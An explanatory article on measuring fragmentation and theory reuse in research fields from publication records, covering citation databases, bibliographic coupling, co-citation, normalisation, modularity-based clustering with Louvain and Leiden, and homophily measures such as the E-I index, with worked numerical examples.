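# Measuring fragmentation and theory reuse in research fields from publication records

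## What do bibliometric measures of a field count?

Bibliometrics is the quantitative study of publications, including who wrote them, when and where they appeared, and which earlier works they cite. Librarians and funders use it to compare journals or universities. Some researchers use it to study a whole field, in particular because they worry that the field is split into groups that do not read one another, or that its theories are used only by the people who proposed them. Psychologists have raised both worries about their own discipline, and people have recently begun to raise them about AI safety.

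Either worry, if true, affects whether a field accumulates knowledge, meaning that later work starts from earlier results and corrects them. Two groups that study the same problem without reading each other will repeat some of each other's experiments, and their results can contradict each other for years without anyone noticing. Criticism gets lost in the same way. Eugene Garfield (1955) began *Citation Indexes for Science* by warning that critical notes drop out of sight while the studies they criticise keep resurfacing. A theory that only its author uses has probably had no independent test, and a field can add such theories every year without getting closer to knowing which are right. But neither separation nor disuse is bad in itself. Groups may ignore each other because they work on unrelated problems, and a theory may lie unused because everyone could see it was wrong.

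### Publication records

Bibliometric measures are computed from publication records, the entries in a bibliographic database. Each record gives a publication's authors, title, date, venue (the journal or conference), references (the earlier works it cites) and usually an abstract. Anyone measuring a field first has to choose a corpus, meaning a set of publications and the rule for selecting them, such as "every article in these three journals" or "every paper with this phrase in its abstract".

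Searchable records of citations were first made for lawyers, who need to know whether a precedent still stands. Since 1873, Shepard's Citations had listed, under each American court case, the later decisions and articles that referred to it. Garfield proposed the same service for science in 1955. Subject headings, the usual way to search at the time, depend on an indexer guessing what future readers will want, whereas an author who cites a paper "is in effect indexing that work from his point of view", and does so for free. Garfield tested the idea on more than 500 articles in one endocrinology journal and found 23 that cited Hans Selye's famous paper on the general adaptation syndrome, the body's response to stress. The main medical index of the day covered those articles but had filed none of them under "Adaptation".

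The Science Citation Index followed in 1963, with 613 journals and 1.4 million citations, and later grew into the Web of Science. Scopus and Google Scholar appeared in 2004, and 2022 brought OpenAlex, a free database that draws mainly on a discontinued Microsoft product and on Crossref, the nonprofit with which publishers register their articles (Borrego and Urbano, 2025, *OpenAlex*).

These databases are incomplete. In November 2025 OpenAlex held 271.3 million works, and Borrego and Urbano found that 40% of them had no abstract and 64% had no references. The second figure probably overstates the problem for research articles, since OpenAlex also holds items like library guides (1.7 million of them). They cite a comparison that is a better guide, covering 16.8 million recent publications that OpenAlex, the Web of Science and Scopus all index. OpenAlex had 586 million references for these,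 about a fifth fewer than the other two, which had 725 and 727 million.

The missing fifth matters more for some fields than for others. OpenAlex drops any reference to a document that it does not index, whereas the Web of Science and Scopus keep such references as secondary entries. In one article that Borrego and Urbano checked by hand, the lost references were three items from the U.S. Department of Education and a scholarly book, although OpenAlex did index the book. A field that publishes much of its work in books, reports or web pages will therefore lose more references than one that keeps to journals. Van Eck and Waltman (2014) point out in *CitNetExplorer* that a book recorded only from other publications' reference lists collects citations but appears to cite nothing. Duplicate author profiles also cause errors, because they divide one person's collaborations among what appear to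 be several people. The economist and Nobel laureate Claudia Goldin had three profiles in OpenAlex.

### What a citation is evidence of

Researchers can draw several kinds of link from these records. The simplest is the direct citation, in which one paper lists another among its references. The link points from the citing paper to the cited one and is either present or absent. A citation network is a graph with publications as nodes and direct citations as links.

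The historian of science Derek de Solla Price was among the first to look at the literature this way, using early data from Garfield's index. In 1965 he estimated that about half of all references go to a fairly small set of recent papers, the "research front", while the other half are scattered across everything ever published. He described the front as divided into separate strips, most of them the work of a few hundred people at most.

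Citation counts include many references that had little influence on the papers citing them. *Status drives how we cite* (Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of researchers who had published in 2015, which asked how much each of two references picked from their paper had influenced the research. The scale ran from 1, where the paper would have been very similar without the reference, to 5, where the reference had motivated the entire project. In all, 9,380 respondents rated 17,154 references, and 54% of the ratings were a 1 or a 2. Respondents knew the contents of references they found while writing up about one point less well, on a five-point scale, than those of references they had known before the project began. Highly cited references were more likely to have been influential. The estimated chance that a reference had shaped a core part of the work was 6.2% if only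 one paper had ever cited it, and 20.6% if ten thousand had.

These are authors' own recollections, and a reference with minor influence may still have had a careful reader. It is reasonable to treat a citation as good evidence that the authors knew of a work and weak evidence that they built on it. This makes it hard to count how often people use a theory, since most mentions in a reference list are not use. Even in Garfield's small trial, several papers listed Selye's article but never referred to it in the text.

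Some citations do not even show that the citing author read the source. Authors sometimes take a claim from an intermediary paper and cite the original, and *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (2025) describes the resulting "telephone effect", in which the claim drifts from what its source reported. More recently, papers have begun to cite works that do not exist, which language models are known to invent. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, searched all the papers from three computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with at least one such reference, half of them at a single conference in late 2025. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) identified 30 such references across 14 papers, all from 2025 and 2026. These numbers are too small to distort a map of a field, and an invented reference does not link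 to a real paper.

Papers also leave out work that influenced them. *Quantitative measures of communication in science* (1986) compared papers with their bibliographies and found that very little of the influence on a paper shows up in its references. So two groups that do not cite each other may still read each other. Even so, the absence of citations is informative. If authors omit influences more or less at random, citations within groups and between groups fall in about the same proportion, and the contrast between them remains. The absence would mislead only if authors were especially prone to leave out the other group, which would itself be worth knowing.

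### Links through a third paper

Two publications can also be linked by the references they share, which is called bibliographic coupling. The number of shared references is the strength of the link. *Creativity in Science and the Link to Cited References* (2018) credits the idea to Robert Fano in 1956 and its popularity to M. M. Kessler. In *Bibliographic coupling between scientific papers*, Kessler (1963) had a large set of papers sorted automatically by this rule, and the resulting groups made logical sense. The reasoning is that a reference list shows an author's intellectual surroundings, so similar lists suggest similar surroundings. Coupling shows that two papers draw on the same sources, even if neither author has heard of the other.

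Co-citation instead links two publications when a later one cites both, and the strength of the link is the number of later publications that do so. Two researchers introduced it independently, Small (1973) in the United States, in *Co-citation in the scientific literature*, and Marshakova-Shaikevich (1973) in the Soviet Union, in *System of Document Connections Based on References*. Small found that co-citation patterns were quite different from coupling patterns but broadly agreed with direct citation patterns.

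The practical difference is time. A paper's references do not change after publication, so coupling is fixed on the day the paper appears, and it works for a paper that came out last week. Co-citation depends on what later authors do. It starts at zero and can keep growing or shifting for decades, which suits anyone who wants to watch a field change. When Marshakova-Shaikevich tried it on the literature on lasers, it produced 13 groups of papers for 1966–67 and 26 for 1968–69. She called co-citation "prospective" and coupling "retrospective". (Usage is not settled: *StatCite* (2026), which describes a dataset of statistics papers, calls coupling the forward-looking one, because it is available at the time of publication.)

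Co-citation is evidence that later authors found a use for both works in the same paper, but it is much weaker evidence that the two works share an idea. *Mapping the Structure of Science*, a chapter of Garfield's later book on citation indexing, describes how Small and Griffith grouped the most heavily cited works of early 1972 by co-citation. Most groups corresponded to recognisable specialties, but one group of 801 biomedical works did not separate properly, however strict they made the grouping rule. Of the 31 works in it with the highest co-citation rates, 29 described laboratory methods, which researchers with little else in common were citing. When Small and Griffith removed the methods papers, 74 separate specialties appeared.

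### Working together, and writing about the same things

A co-authorship network has authors as its nodes and joint papers as its links. It is the strongest evidence of contact on this list, because people who write a paper together have nearly always dealt with each other. It also records the least contact, because it omits discussions between colleagues who talk regularly for years but never publish together.

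Text similarity can be measured without data on authors or references. The older method counts the words that two titles or abstracts share. The newer one turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts on similar subjects lie close together. Both methods give evidence that two papers cover the same subject, but not that their authors have read each other's work. Two groups that use different words for the same phenomenon can also look further apart than they are, although embeddings are meant to reduce this problem.

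### Three ways for a field to be split

People often call a field "fragmented" without saying which of three kinds of separation they mean. Social separation means that two groups do not work together, and it is usually measured by co-authorship. Citation separation means that their papers do not cite each other, do not cite the same sources, or are not cited together in later papers. Subject separation means that they write about different things.

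These measures can give different results for the same papers. In an invented example, ten economists and ten clinical psychologists study why people put things off, and each group publishes ten papers. No paper has authors from both groups or cites a paper from the other group, so co-authorship and direct citation show a total split. But all twenty abstracts are about delay and self-control, so a measure of text similarity groups them together. Eight papers in each group use the same questionnaire and cite the article that introduced it, so bibliographic coupling also links the groups, though only through a shared tool. If someone then writes a review that cites three papers from each group, that review creates nine co-citation links between the groups, even though neither group has changed how it works.

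This literature is completely fragmented on two of the measures and hardly fragmented on the other three. Someone worried about whether knowledge accumulates would look for this combination, in which two groups study the same subject but never cite each other. If they studied different subjects, the lack of citations would be an ordinary division of labour. Groups can also be linked socially but not by subject, as when a statistician writes papers with a cancer group and with some ecologists, even though neither group's work is relevant to the other's.

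Real data show the same kind of mismatch. In *Scholarly network similarities*, Yan and Ding used papers from 59 library and information science journals to build six networks of the same institutions, based on direct citation, co-citation, coupling, co-authorship, shared title words and shared topics. For 2006–2010, Georgia State University, the University of Georgia, Minnesota and British Columbia are in one co-citation group but four different co-authorship groups. Minnesota and Pittsburgh are in the same co-authorship group but in different groups for direct citation, co-citation and coupling.

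Yan and Ding also measured the distance between whole networks, on a scale from 0 for identical to 1 for entirely different. The citation-based networks were similar, with distances of 0.26 between direct citation and co-citation and 0.29 between direct citation and coupling. The largest distance, 0.99, was between the co-authorship and topic networks, but it should be read with some caution because the networks differ so much in size. With 785 co-authorship links and 576,065 topic links, the distance could not have fallen below about 0.96 even if every pair of collaborating institutions had also shared a topic. The distance of 0.77 between co-authorship and direct citation is less affected by this problem, so it is better evidence that whom researchers work with and whom they cite are partly separate.

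Citation networks rarely contain large groups of papers that are completely separate from each other. In *Clustering Scientific Publications Based on Citation Relations*, Šubelj, van Eck and Waltman (2015) built citation networks for scientometrics (the quantitative study of science), library and information science, physics, and science as a whole. They excluded papers with no link to any other paper in the corpus, about one in six in scientometrics. Of the remaining papers, between 94.0% and 99.3% belonged to the giant component, the largest set of papers connected by chains of citations. A field that has split will therefore normally still be connected by some citations. The split consists in links being denser within groups than between them, and measuring that difference requires first deciding where the boundaries between groups are.

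## How are research clusters found from citations?

To find research clusters computationally, researchers choose a corpus, link its publications, adjust the links so that famous works do not dominate, divide the network into clusters, and name the clusters. Each step involves a choice, and some choices change the resulting map a great deal.

### Choosing the corpus

Researchers usually select papers by keyword or by journal. Šubelj and colleagues mapped scientometrics using all 2,402 articles and reviews that three journals published between 2009 and 2013. Van Eck and Waltman point out that both methods miss relevant papers, because some lack the keyword and others appeared in other journals. Their CitNetExplorer software can instead start from a core set of papers and add the papers they cite and the papers that cite them. The user sets how many citation links a paper needs to be included.

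Raimbault (2017), in *Exploration of an Interdisciplinary Scientific Landscape*, built a corpus by following citations from 927 articles in the geography journal *Cybergeo*. The search collected the works those articles cite and the papers that cite either the articles or those works, about 400,000 items. Raimbault dropped items with only one citation link, then clustered a network of 107,164 items.

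Growing a corpus along citations can hide a split in a field. A group that neither cites the core papers nor is cited by them never enters the corpus, so the field will look more connected than it is. Dropping weakly linked papers has the same effect. A keyword search can make a field look more fragmented than it is, because it picks up papers that share a word with the field and little else, and these can look like isolated groups.

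### Counting the links

This example uses five invented papers to show the arithmetic. Papers 1 and 2 each cite two works, P and Q. Paper 3 cites P, Q and R. Papers 4 and 5 each cite R and S.

Papers 1 to 5 don't cite each other, so a corpus of only those five has no direct citations. Adding P, Q, R and S to the corpus brings the number to 11.

Bibliographic coupling links the citing papers. Papers 1, 2 and 3 all cite P and Q, so each pair among them has a coupling strength of 2. Papers 4 and 5 also have a strength of 2, because they share R and S. Paper 3 shares only R with papers 4 and 5, so its link to each has a strength of 1. Papers 1 and 2 share no references with papers 4 and 5.

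Co-citation links two works when the same paper cites both, and the strength of the link is the number of papers that do. P and Q have a strength of 3 because three papers cite both. R and S have a strength of 2, from papers 4 and 5. P and R have a strength of 1, as do Q and R, because only paper 3 cites either pair. No paper cites S with P or Q.

Let c_ik be 1 if publication i cites publication k, and 0 if it does not. The coupling strength of i and j is the sum of c_ik × c_jk over all k, and their co-citation strength is the sum of c_ki × c_kj over all k. In *A principled methodology for comparing relatedness measures for clustering publications*, Waltman, Boyack and colleagues (2019) let k run over every publication in the database, not only those in the corpus. Including outside publications makes a large difference, as Boyack and Klavans (2010) showed with a diagram of nine articles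 in *Co-Citation Analysis, Bibliographic Coupling, and Direct Citation*. With only references to works inside the set, coupling could place two of the nine articles in a cluster. With references to four outside works as well, it placed all nine.

### Stopping famous works from dominating

Raw co-citation counts are biased towards works that everyone cites. Suppose all five papers also cite T, a statistics textbook. Papers 3, 4 and 5 then cite both R and T, so that pair has a co-citation strength of 3. R and S have a strength of only 2, so by raw counts R is more closely related to the textbook than to S, a work on the same subject.

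Normalisation corrects for this by adjusting for how often each work is cited. The cosine divides a pair's co-citation count by the square root of the product of the two works' citation counts. P, Q and R have three citations each and S has two. The cosine of P and Q is 3/√(3×3) = 1.0, that of R and S is 2/√(3×2) = 0.82, and that of P and R is 1/√(3×3) = 0.33. T has five citations, so the cosine of T and R is 3/√(5×3) = 0.77, which puts the pair slightly below R and S after normalisation.

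Association strength divides by the product itself, without the square root. Multiplying the result by the number of citing papers, here five, gives the ratio of a pair's actual co-citations to the number expected if the papers had picked their references independently.

| Pair | Co-citations | Cosine | Observed ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 3 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| R and S | 2 | 0.82 | 1.67 |
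| P and R, Q and R | 1 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| T and P, T and Q, T and R | 3 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| T and S | 2 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

The textbook scores exactly 1.00 with every other work. Every paper cites it, so finding it next to R in a reference list gives no information about R. The laboratory methods papers that linked 801 biomedical works in Small and Griffith's early map were similar, though less extreme. The cosine reduces this problem, and association strength removes it in this example.

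Boyack and Klavans used a modified cosine that subtracts the expected value before dividing, so only pairs cited together more often than expected have a positive link. Their earlier maps of journals and of papers had been more accurate with normalised measures than with raw counts. Before computing coupling, they removed every reference cited by more than 500 papers in the corpus, and afterwards they kept only the 5 to 15 strongest links of each paper.

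Wallace, Gingras and Duhon (2008), in *A new approach for detecting scientific specialties from raw cocitation networks*, argued against normalising cocitation counts. Their reasons were that researchers have many similarity measures to choose from, that different measures can produce different groups, and that turning similarities into groups has usually needed an arbitrary cut-off. These objections have some force against older clustering methods. But Wallace and colleagues could do without normalisation partly because modularity, the method they used to divide the network, makes a similar correction.

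### Dividing the network

The earliest maps of science used single-link clustering, which joins any two works whose link is stronger than some threshold and treats each connected group as a cluster. Klavans and Boyack (2015), in *Which type of citation analysis generates the most accurate taxonomy*, recount how Small and Griffith did this in 1974 for 1,832 highly cited works with 20,414 co-citation links, about as much as computers of the time could handle. The rule produces chains, so two works can share a cluster without being directly linked. With a cosine threshold of 0.3, the example's works P, Q, R and S form one cluster because R has a weak link to P and a strong one to S. P and S end up together although no paper cites both.

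Modularity instead gives a score to any proposed division, and the best division is the one with the highest score. It is the share of links that fall inside clusters, minus the share that would do so by chance:

$$\text{modularity} = \sum_c \left[ \frac{L_c}{m} - \left( \frac{d_c}{2m} \right)^2 \right]$$

The sum runs over the clusters c. L_c is the total strength of the links inside cluster c, and m is the total strength of all links in the network. A node's degree is the total strength of the links attached to it, and d_c is the sum of the degrees of the nodes in c. Every link has two ends, so the network has 2m ends, of which d_c belong to c. If someone cut all the links and rejoined the ends at random, the share of links with both ends in c would be about (d_c/2m)², which is the subtracted term.

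In the co-citation network of P, Q, R and S (without the textbook), the links have strengths 3, 1, 1 and 2, which add up to m = 7. P, Q and R each have degree 4, and S has degree 2.

- The split {P,Q}, {R,S} has 3 + 2 = 5 units of link strength inside clusters. The degrees add up to 8 in one cluster and 6 in the other, so the score is 5/7 − (64 + 36)/196 = 5/7 − 100/196 = 0.20.
- The split {P,Q,R}, {S} also has 5 units inside clusters, but the degrees are 12 and 2. The score is 5/7 − 148/196 = −0.04.
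- A single cluster of all four works has every link inside it and scores 7/7 − 196/196 = 0.

Four works can be grouped in 15 ways, and {P,Q}, {R,S} has the highest score of them all.

Modularity values from different kinds of network are hard to compare. Grouping papers 1 to 3 together and 4 and 5 together has a modularity of 0.22 on the coupling links. The matching split on the direct citations, with P and Q added to one group and R and S to the other, has a modularity of 0.39, even though the five papers and their references are the same.

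Adding a single popular work, the textbook T, to the raw co-citation network also cuts the highest possible modularity from 0.20 to 0.04. With T included, using association strengths instead of raw counts gives 0.10, and T fits equally well in either cluster. Wallace and colleagues relied on modularity to correct for popular works, and it does, but normalising the counts first makes the groups stand out more.

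### Louvain and Leiden

Checking every way to divide works into clusters is feasible for four works but not for four thousand, since even ten works can be divided in 115,975 ways. Practical algorithms therefore search for a good division, which may not be the best one. The most widely used is the Louvain algorithm, which Vincent Blondel and colleagues published in 2008.

Louvain starts with every node in its own cluster, which gives a modularity of −0.27 in the example. It then goes through the nodes one at a time, computes how modularity would change if the node joined each neighbour's cluster, and makes the move with the largest gain, if any move raises modularity. Moving P into Q's cluster raises modularity by 0.27, while moving it into R's would lower it by 0.02, so P joins Q. Moving R into S's cluster raises modularity by 0.20, while moving it into the cluster of P and Q would lower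 it by 0.04, so R joins S. After that, no single move raises modularity. The algorithm now treats each cluster as one node, adds up the links between clusters, and repeats the steps on the smaller network. The links between the two clusters in the example have a total strength of 2, and merging the clusters would lower modularity by 0.20, so the algorithm stops.

On a large network the algorithm runs several such rounds, each giving a coarser map. Wallace and colleagues kept the clusters from the first round because those corresponded best to scientific specialties. The method is fast. They report that Blondel's program took 152 minutes on a network of 118 million nodes and a billion links.

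Louvain can leave two groups of papers that never cite each other in the same cluster, so a map of a divided field may show one community where there are two. This can happen when a single paper connects the groups and later moves to another cluster where it has more links. Louvain considers moving papers only one at a time, and each remaining paper has all its links inside the cluster, so no single move helps. Once the algorithm has turned the cluster into a single node, it can no longer split it.

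Unlike Louvain, the Leiden algorithm, which Traag, Waltman and van Eck published in 2019, guarantees that every cluster it returns is connected. After moving the papers, it adds a step that rebuilds each cluster from single papers, merging only those that are well connected to each other. If a cluster splits into several parts, each part becomes a separate node in the next round, so the parts can still join different clusters. Leiden can also run faster than Louvain because, after the first pass, it revisits only nodes whose neighbours have moved.

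### How many clusters?

Both algorithms usually take a resolution parameter, γ (gamma), which multiplies the subtracted term in the modularity formula. A higher γ produces more and smaller clusters because it increases the amount subtracted for keeping nodes together. Ordinary modularity has γ = 1. In the example, a single cluster scores best when γ is below 0.58, and the split {P,Q}, {R,S} scores best from there up to about 2.6. Between 2.6 and 3.5, the best division separates P from Q but keeps R with S, even though papers always cite P and Q together. This happens because P and Q have more links in total than R and S, so more is subtracted for keeping them together. Above 3.5, every work is in its own cluster.

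Waltman and colleagues used a different score, which physicists call the constant Potts model. For every pair of publications in the same cluster, the score adds the strength of their link minus γ, so γ acts as a minimum average link strength. With the cosines above, P, Q, R and S form one cluster if γ is below 0.17 and two clusters if it is between 0.17 and 0.82. The score avoids modularity's resolution limit, a tendency to merge small clusters in large networks.

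The choice of γ can greatly change the number of clusters. Klavans and Boyack clustered 48.5 million documents by direct citation and set γ to different values, along with a minimum cluster size. The lowest value of γ gave 114 clusters, and the highest, which was a thousand times larger, gave 91,726. If a study reports that a field "has five communities", that number therefore depends partly on the settings the researchers chose.

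### A map of physics

In *Community Structure of the Physical Review Citation Network*, Chen and Redner (2009) mapped more than a century of physics from the Physical Review journals. From 433,452 articles, they kept the 2,920 with more than 100 citations and the 11,749 citations among them. They repeatedly divided this network for as long as modularity rose. This produced 274 clusters with a modularity of 0.543, compared with 0.18 to 0.25 for randomly rewired versions of the network.

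The largest cluster held 191 papers on elementary particles, and others in the top ten covered quantum information, semiconductors, and superconductivity (four separate clusters), all topics a physicist would recognise. As a check, running the Louvain algorithm on the same network put about 87% of the papers in the same clusters.

The links between clusters were weak. Chen and Redner measured each link as the number of citations between two clusters divided by the number possible. Only 17 of the 393 links exceeded 1%, and 16 of those joined clusters within the same broad area of physics. The other joined charge density waves to the Hubbard model, a standard description of interacting electrons, through three citations made because the same equation appears in both subjects.

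Some cluster boundaries are close calls. Papers on the theory of the fractional quantum Hall effect, in which electrons confined to a thin layer behave collectively, form one cluster, and papers on the experiments form another. These two clusters have the strongest link on the whole map, and merging them would lower modularity by only about 0.00001. The algorithm has to put the papers in one cluster or two even when the difference is this small, so the boundary is weak evidence of a split between theorists and experimenters.

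The choice of corpus can also make a field look more or less divided. Chen and Redner left out *Reviews of Modern Physics* because review articles cite widely and so connect distant subjects. Including this one journal lowered modularity modestly, to 0.514.

### Which clustering method works best?

Šubelj and colleagues ran 30 clustering methods, including Louvain, on citation networks from the Web of Science and compared them on cluster sizes, stability and speed. On the library and information science network, with 32,628 papers, the number of clusters ranged from 488 with Louvain to more than 3,800 with COPRA. The share of citations that stayed inside clusters ranged from 29% to 86%. The same literature could therefore appear to form mostly separate clusters or heavily linked ones, depending on the method.

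Statistics alone could not show which clustering was right, so two of the researchers, van Eck and Waltman, examined the clusters for their own field, scientometrics. The Graclus method split the literature on the h-index (a measure of a researcher's citation record) into four clusters, three of which covered much the same topics. Another method put nearly all of scientometrics, 3,808 papers, into a single cluster. Louvain, with its resolution parameter raised to 10 to get clusters of a useful size, produced some large clusters with no recognisable topic, including ones in which many papers dealt with a particular region, such as China or Africa.

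The researchers preferred Infomap, which models a random walk from paper to paper along the network's links and groups papers among which the walker tends to stay for a long time. Its clusters matched topics they recognised, such as webometrics, peer review and university rankings. However, it put more than a quarter of all papers into clusters of fewer than 15, and in clusters of under 100 papers, often about a quarter of the members had little to do with the main topic.

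Van Eck and Waltman's preference for Infomap is the judgment of two people about one small field, and most of the methods they compared ran on default settings. Their judgment is more credible because the 30 methods included a modularity-based one they had developed themselves. Still, the choice of method depends on what the map is for. Small, coherent clusters suit someone looking for topics, but someone asking whether a field has split into two camps may want the broad divisions that van Eck and Waltman found unhelpful.

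### Which kind of link gives the most accurate map?

Nobody has a correct map of science, so researchers rank bibliographic coupling, co-citation and direct citation by comparing their results with a substitute. The rankings have depended on which substitute they chose and how many years of literature they used.

Boyack and Klavans (2010) clustered 2,153,769 biomedical articles from 2004 to 2008 in three ways, by bibliographic coupling, co-citation and direct citation. They checked whether papers in a cluster had more similar wording than papers in random clusters of the same size, and whether papers that acknowledged the same grant ended up together, using 43,442 grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Coupling did best on both checks, co-citation was a close second and direct citation was last. Their scores for similar wording were 0.086, 0.082 and 0.061, respectively. A hybrid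 that treated the words of titles and abstracts as extra references did 1.7% better than coupling.

Five years later the same two researchers, Klavans and Boyack, ranked direct citation first, coupling second and co-citation last. This time their standard was a set of 37,207 articles from 2010 with at least 100 references each. They reasoned that a long reference list is an expert's view of what belongs to a topic, so an accurate map should put most of the list into a few clusters. At the finest level of detail, the direct citation map concentrated the references best for 86% of these articles and the coupling map for 14%, while the co-citation map was almost never best. Klavans and Boyack had worked with co-citation for a decade and announced that they would stop using it.

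Direct citation rose from last place to first partly because the corpus covered more years. A direct citation counts only if both papers are in the corpus, and most of what a paper cites is too old to be in a five-year corpus. The 2015 direct citation map covered 17 years and also included older works that papers in the database had cited at least twice.

The 2015 comparison also favoured direct citation for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The standard itself consisted of direct citations, as Klavans and Boyack acknowledged. They replied that the 37,207 test articles supplied only 0.9% of the links in the map. That share is too small for the test articles to have shaped the clusters, but authors' citing habits still affect both the map and the standard. The coupling map also came from a single year's papers and covered far fewer older works, which lowered its score because any reference missing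 from a map counted as a cluster of its own.

For example, one article they examined closely had 92 usable references. The direct citation map put 44 of them in one cluster, the coupling map put 39 and the co-citation map put 7. Direct citation and coupling gave similar results, and much of the gap in their scores came from coverage. The poor result for co-citation is harder to explain by coverage.

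Waltman, Boyack and colleagues proposed stricter rules for comparing maps of research clusters. They argued that a test is informative only if its errors are unrelated to those of the maps being tested, so citation-based maps should be judged by text and text-based maps by citations. They also compared only maps of equal granularity, meaning that the squared sizes of the clusters add up to the same total. Without that rule, the map with larger clusters has an advantage, and a single cluster containing everything would always score best.

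When clusters were judged by similarity of wording, coupling did better than both direct citation and co-citation on publications in cell biology, condensed matter physics and economics. Adding outside publications that had citation links to at least two papers in the corpus brought direct citation level with coupling or slightly ahead of it. This is the best designed of the three comparisons. It suggests that for a young field, or any corpus covering a few years, coupling is a sensible default and direct citation needs publications from outside the corpus.

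All of these tests reward maps that group papers by topic. Boyack and Klavans made this point in 2010, adding that a research front also has a social side, for which they knew of no accuracy measure. The rankings are therefore of limited use for studying fragmentation. The invented economists and psychologists who shared a questionnaire but never cited each other could land in one coupling cluster, which would be correct on a map of topics but would hide the split between them. Direct citation is better for finding such a split, even if it scores lower as a map of topics.

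### Links from text

Some recent maps replace citations with embeddings. In a typical procedure, *Changing topic bias in biomedical science maps* (2024) uses a language model called SPECTER to embed each paper's title and abstract, and computes the cosine between every pair of embeddings. It keeps each paper's 20 strongest links and clusters the resulting network the same way as a citation network. The method works for papers that have no references in the database, if they have abstracts.

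A map of paper embeddings does not replace a citation map, even if the embeddings come from SPECTER, which was trained on citations. *Topic Is Not Agenda* (2026) finds that papers with similar embeddings are often not neighbours in a well-made citation map that combines coupling and co-citation links, even when the model was trained on citations. Researchers also still cluster citation networks directly; *Clustering scientific publications* (2025), for instance, tests the Louvain and Leiden algorithms on Web of Science data.

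### Naming the clusters

An algorithm returns lists of papers, and somebody has to decide what each list is about. One way is to count words. Wallace and colleagues used co-citation to cluster the 100 authors most cited in physics journals between 1905 and 1911, then looked at the titles of the papers citing each cluster. "Relativity" and "radiation" marked one cluster, "gases" and "pressure" another, and "electrical" and "oscillations" a third.

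These clusters match what historians know of the period, although the network's modularity was only about 0.023. Physics was then a small field in which papers cited almost all the leading authors together at some point, much as the five invented papers all cite the textbook. Chen and Redner mention a rule of thumb that real clusters have a modularity of about 0.3 or more, but by that rule physics in 1905 would have had no specialties.

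Raimbault named clusters from the titles of their most cited works. The *Cybergeo* network had 29 clusters, and the larger ones included Ecology, Social Geography, Urban Studies, Complex Networks and Agent-based Modeling. Raimbault notes that these names describe different kinds of things. Agent-based modelling is a method, urban studies is defined by what it studies, and most papers in the Urban Studies cluster could also count as social geography. The names make the clusters seem separate, although some of them overlap.

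Language models can now write the names and descriptions of clusters. In *How Much Structure Do LLMs Need?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) took 100 published reviews that described clusters of papers, rebuilt each review's corpus from its search query, and clustered it again with Louvain. They then gave language models different amounts of help in describing the clusters. To score the descriptions, they assigned each paper to the description it most resembled and compared the resulting groups with the Louvain clusters. A score of 1 means the groupings are identical, and 0 means they match no better than chance.

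For clusters based on coupling, the typical score was 0.05 when the model received only the search query, 0.08 when it also received the titles and abstracts of all the papers, and 0.18 when it received the papers already sorted into their clusters. For clusters based on direct citation, the scores were 0.11, 0.13 and 0.32. The models were poor at finding clusters themselves and better at describing clusters that Louvain had already found.

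The descriptions from the published reviews scored only 0.05, but the reviewers wrote them to describe the clusters in their own original analyses, not to help anyone reassign papers to Louvain's clusters. The low score therefore does not mean that the models understood the fields better than the reviewers did.

Even the best cluster descriptions score low. Someone who sorted the papers using only the clusters' names and descriptions would misplace many of them. So when a study reports that papers in the "safety" cluster rarely cite those in the "ethics" cluster, readers need to see which papers are in each one.

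## How is the isolation of a cluster measured?

To call a cluster isolated, a researcher has to measure how connected it is to the rest of the field and know roughly how much connection to expect. Finding clusters is not enough, because every large field has specialties whose members mostly cite each other. Chen and Redner's 274 clusters of physics papers, on their own, show only that physicists specialise.

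### Is there any connection at all?

The simplest measure is the share of nodes in the giant component, the largest connected part of the network. In an invented co-citation network of four works, P and Q are linked to each other and to R, and R is linked to S. All four works are connected, so the share is 100%. Without the links from R to P and Q, the network would split into two pairs and the share would fall to 50%.

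A low share of nodes in the giant component is good evidence of a split, but a high share is weak evidence against one, because a few links can join two groups. Newman's *Mixing patterns in networks* gives equations for the size of the giant component in a random network whose nodes belong to groups. If there are two equally large groups and nodes have four links on average, the giant component contains about 98% of the nodes whether half of all links run between the groups or only one in a hundred does. Links within each group already connect almost all of its nodes, directly or indirectly, so a few links between the groups join nearly the whole network.

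The giant component's share also depends on which papers are included as nodes. *StatCite*, the dataset of 189,101 statistics papers, reports that the giant component holds 98.97% of the nodes in its co-citation network and 99.31% in its coupling network. Those networks leave out papers with no links, and the giant components hold 58% and 69% of all papers in the corpus. The unlinked papers are not necessarily isolated, since many are recent and the dataset includes only citations among its 62 chosen journals.

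Reachability and path length give more detail. Reachability is the share of node pairs, with one node from each group, that are connected by any route. Path length is the number of links on the shortest route between two nodes. In the example, all four pairs between {P,Q} and {R,S} are connected, with an average path length of 1.5 links, compared with 1 link inside the groups. P reaches S in two links, through R.

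A single popular work can make every route short. The textbook T, for example, would have a direct co-citation link to each of the other works, so P would be two steps from S even if nobody ever cited R with P or Q. Direct citations also point only backwards in time, so if routes must follow their direction, no two papers can reach each other both ways. Ignoring direction avoids this, but then any two papers that cite the same source are at most two steps apart. In either case, a chain of five citations is no evidence that an idea travelled along it.

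### Counting the links that stay inside

Homophily is the tendency of links to join nodes of the same kind, and the most direct measure of it is the share of links that stay inside groups. In the example, PQ and RS account for 5 of the 7 units of link strength, so the share is 71%. The E-I index, which David Krackhardt and Robert Stern introduced in 1988, uses the same counts. With E as the number of links between groups (external) and I as the number inside them (internal), it is

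$$\text{E-I index} = \frac{E - I}{E + I}$$

The example gives (2 − 5)/7 = −0.43. The index runs from −1, where every link is internal, to +1, where every link is external. *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (2026) describes it as widely adopted for measuring homophily among social media users. This version adds up link strengths instead of counting links, an approach that *Heterogeneity of Global and Local Connectivity in Spatial Network Structures* (2016) used for world migration. The index equals one minus twice the internal share, so the two contain the same information.

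We can't tell from either number whether 71% is high without knowing how much of the link strength would fall inside the two groups by chance. The chance term in the modularity formula puts that share at 51%, so 71% is 20 percentage points higher than expected by chance.

Saxena, Kumar and Meena (2025) point out in *Homophily in Complex Networks* that an E-I index of 0 indicates random mixing for two groups of equal size, but not in general. With ten equal groups, random linking makes 10% of links internal, which gives an index of +0.80. With one group of 90% of the nodes and another of 10%, it makes 82% of links internal, which gives an index of −0.64. A field in which 82% of citations stay inside their own group may therefore have no in-group preference, so the raw percentage is hard to interpret without the share expected from random linking.

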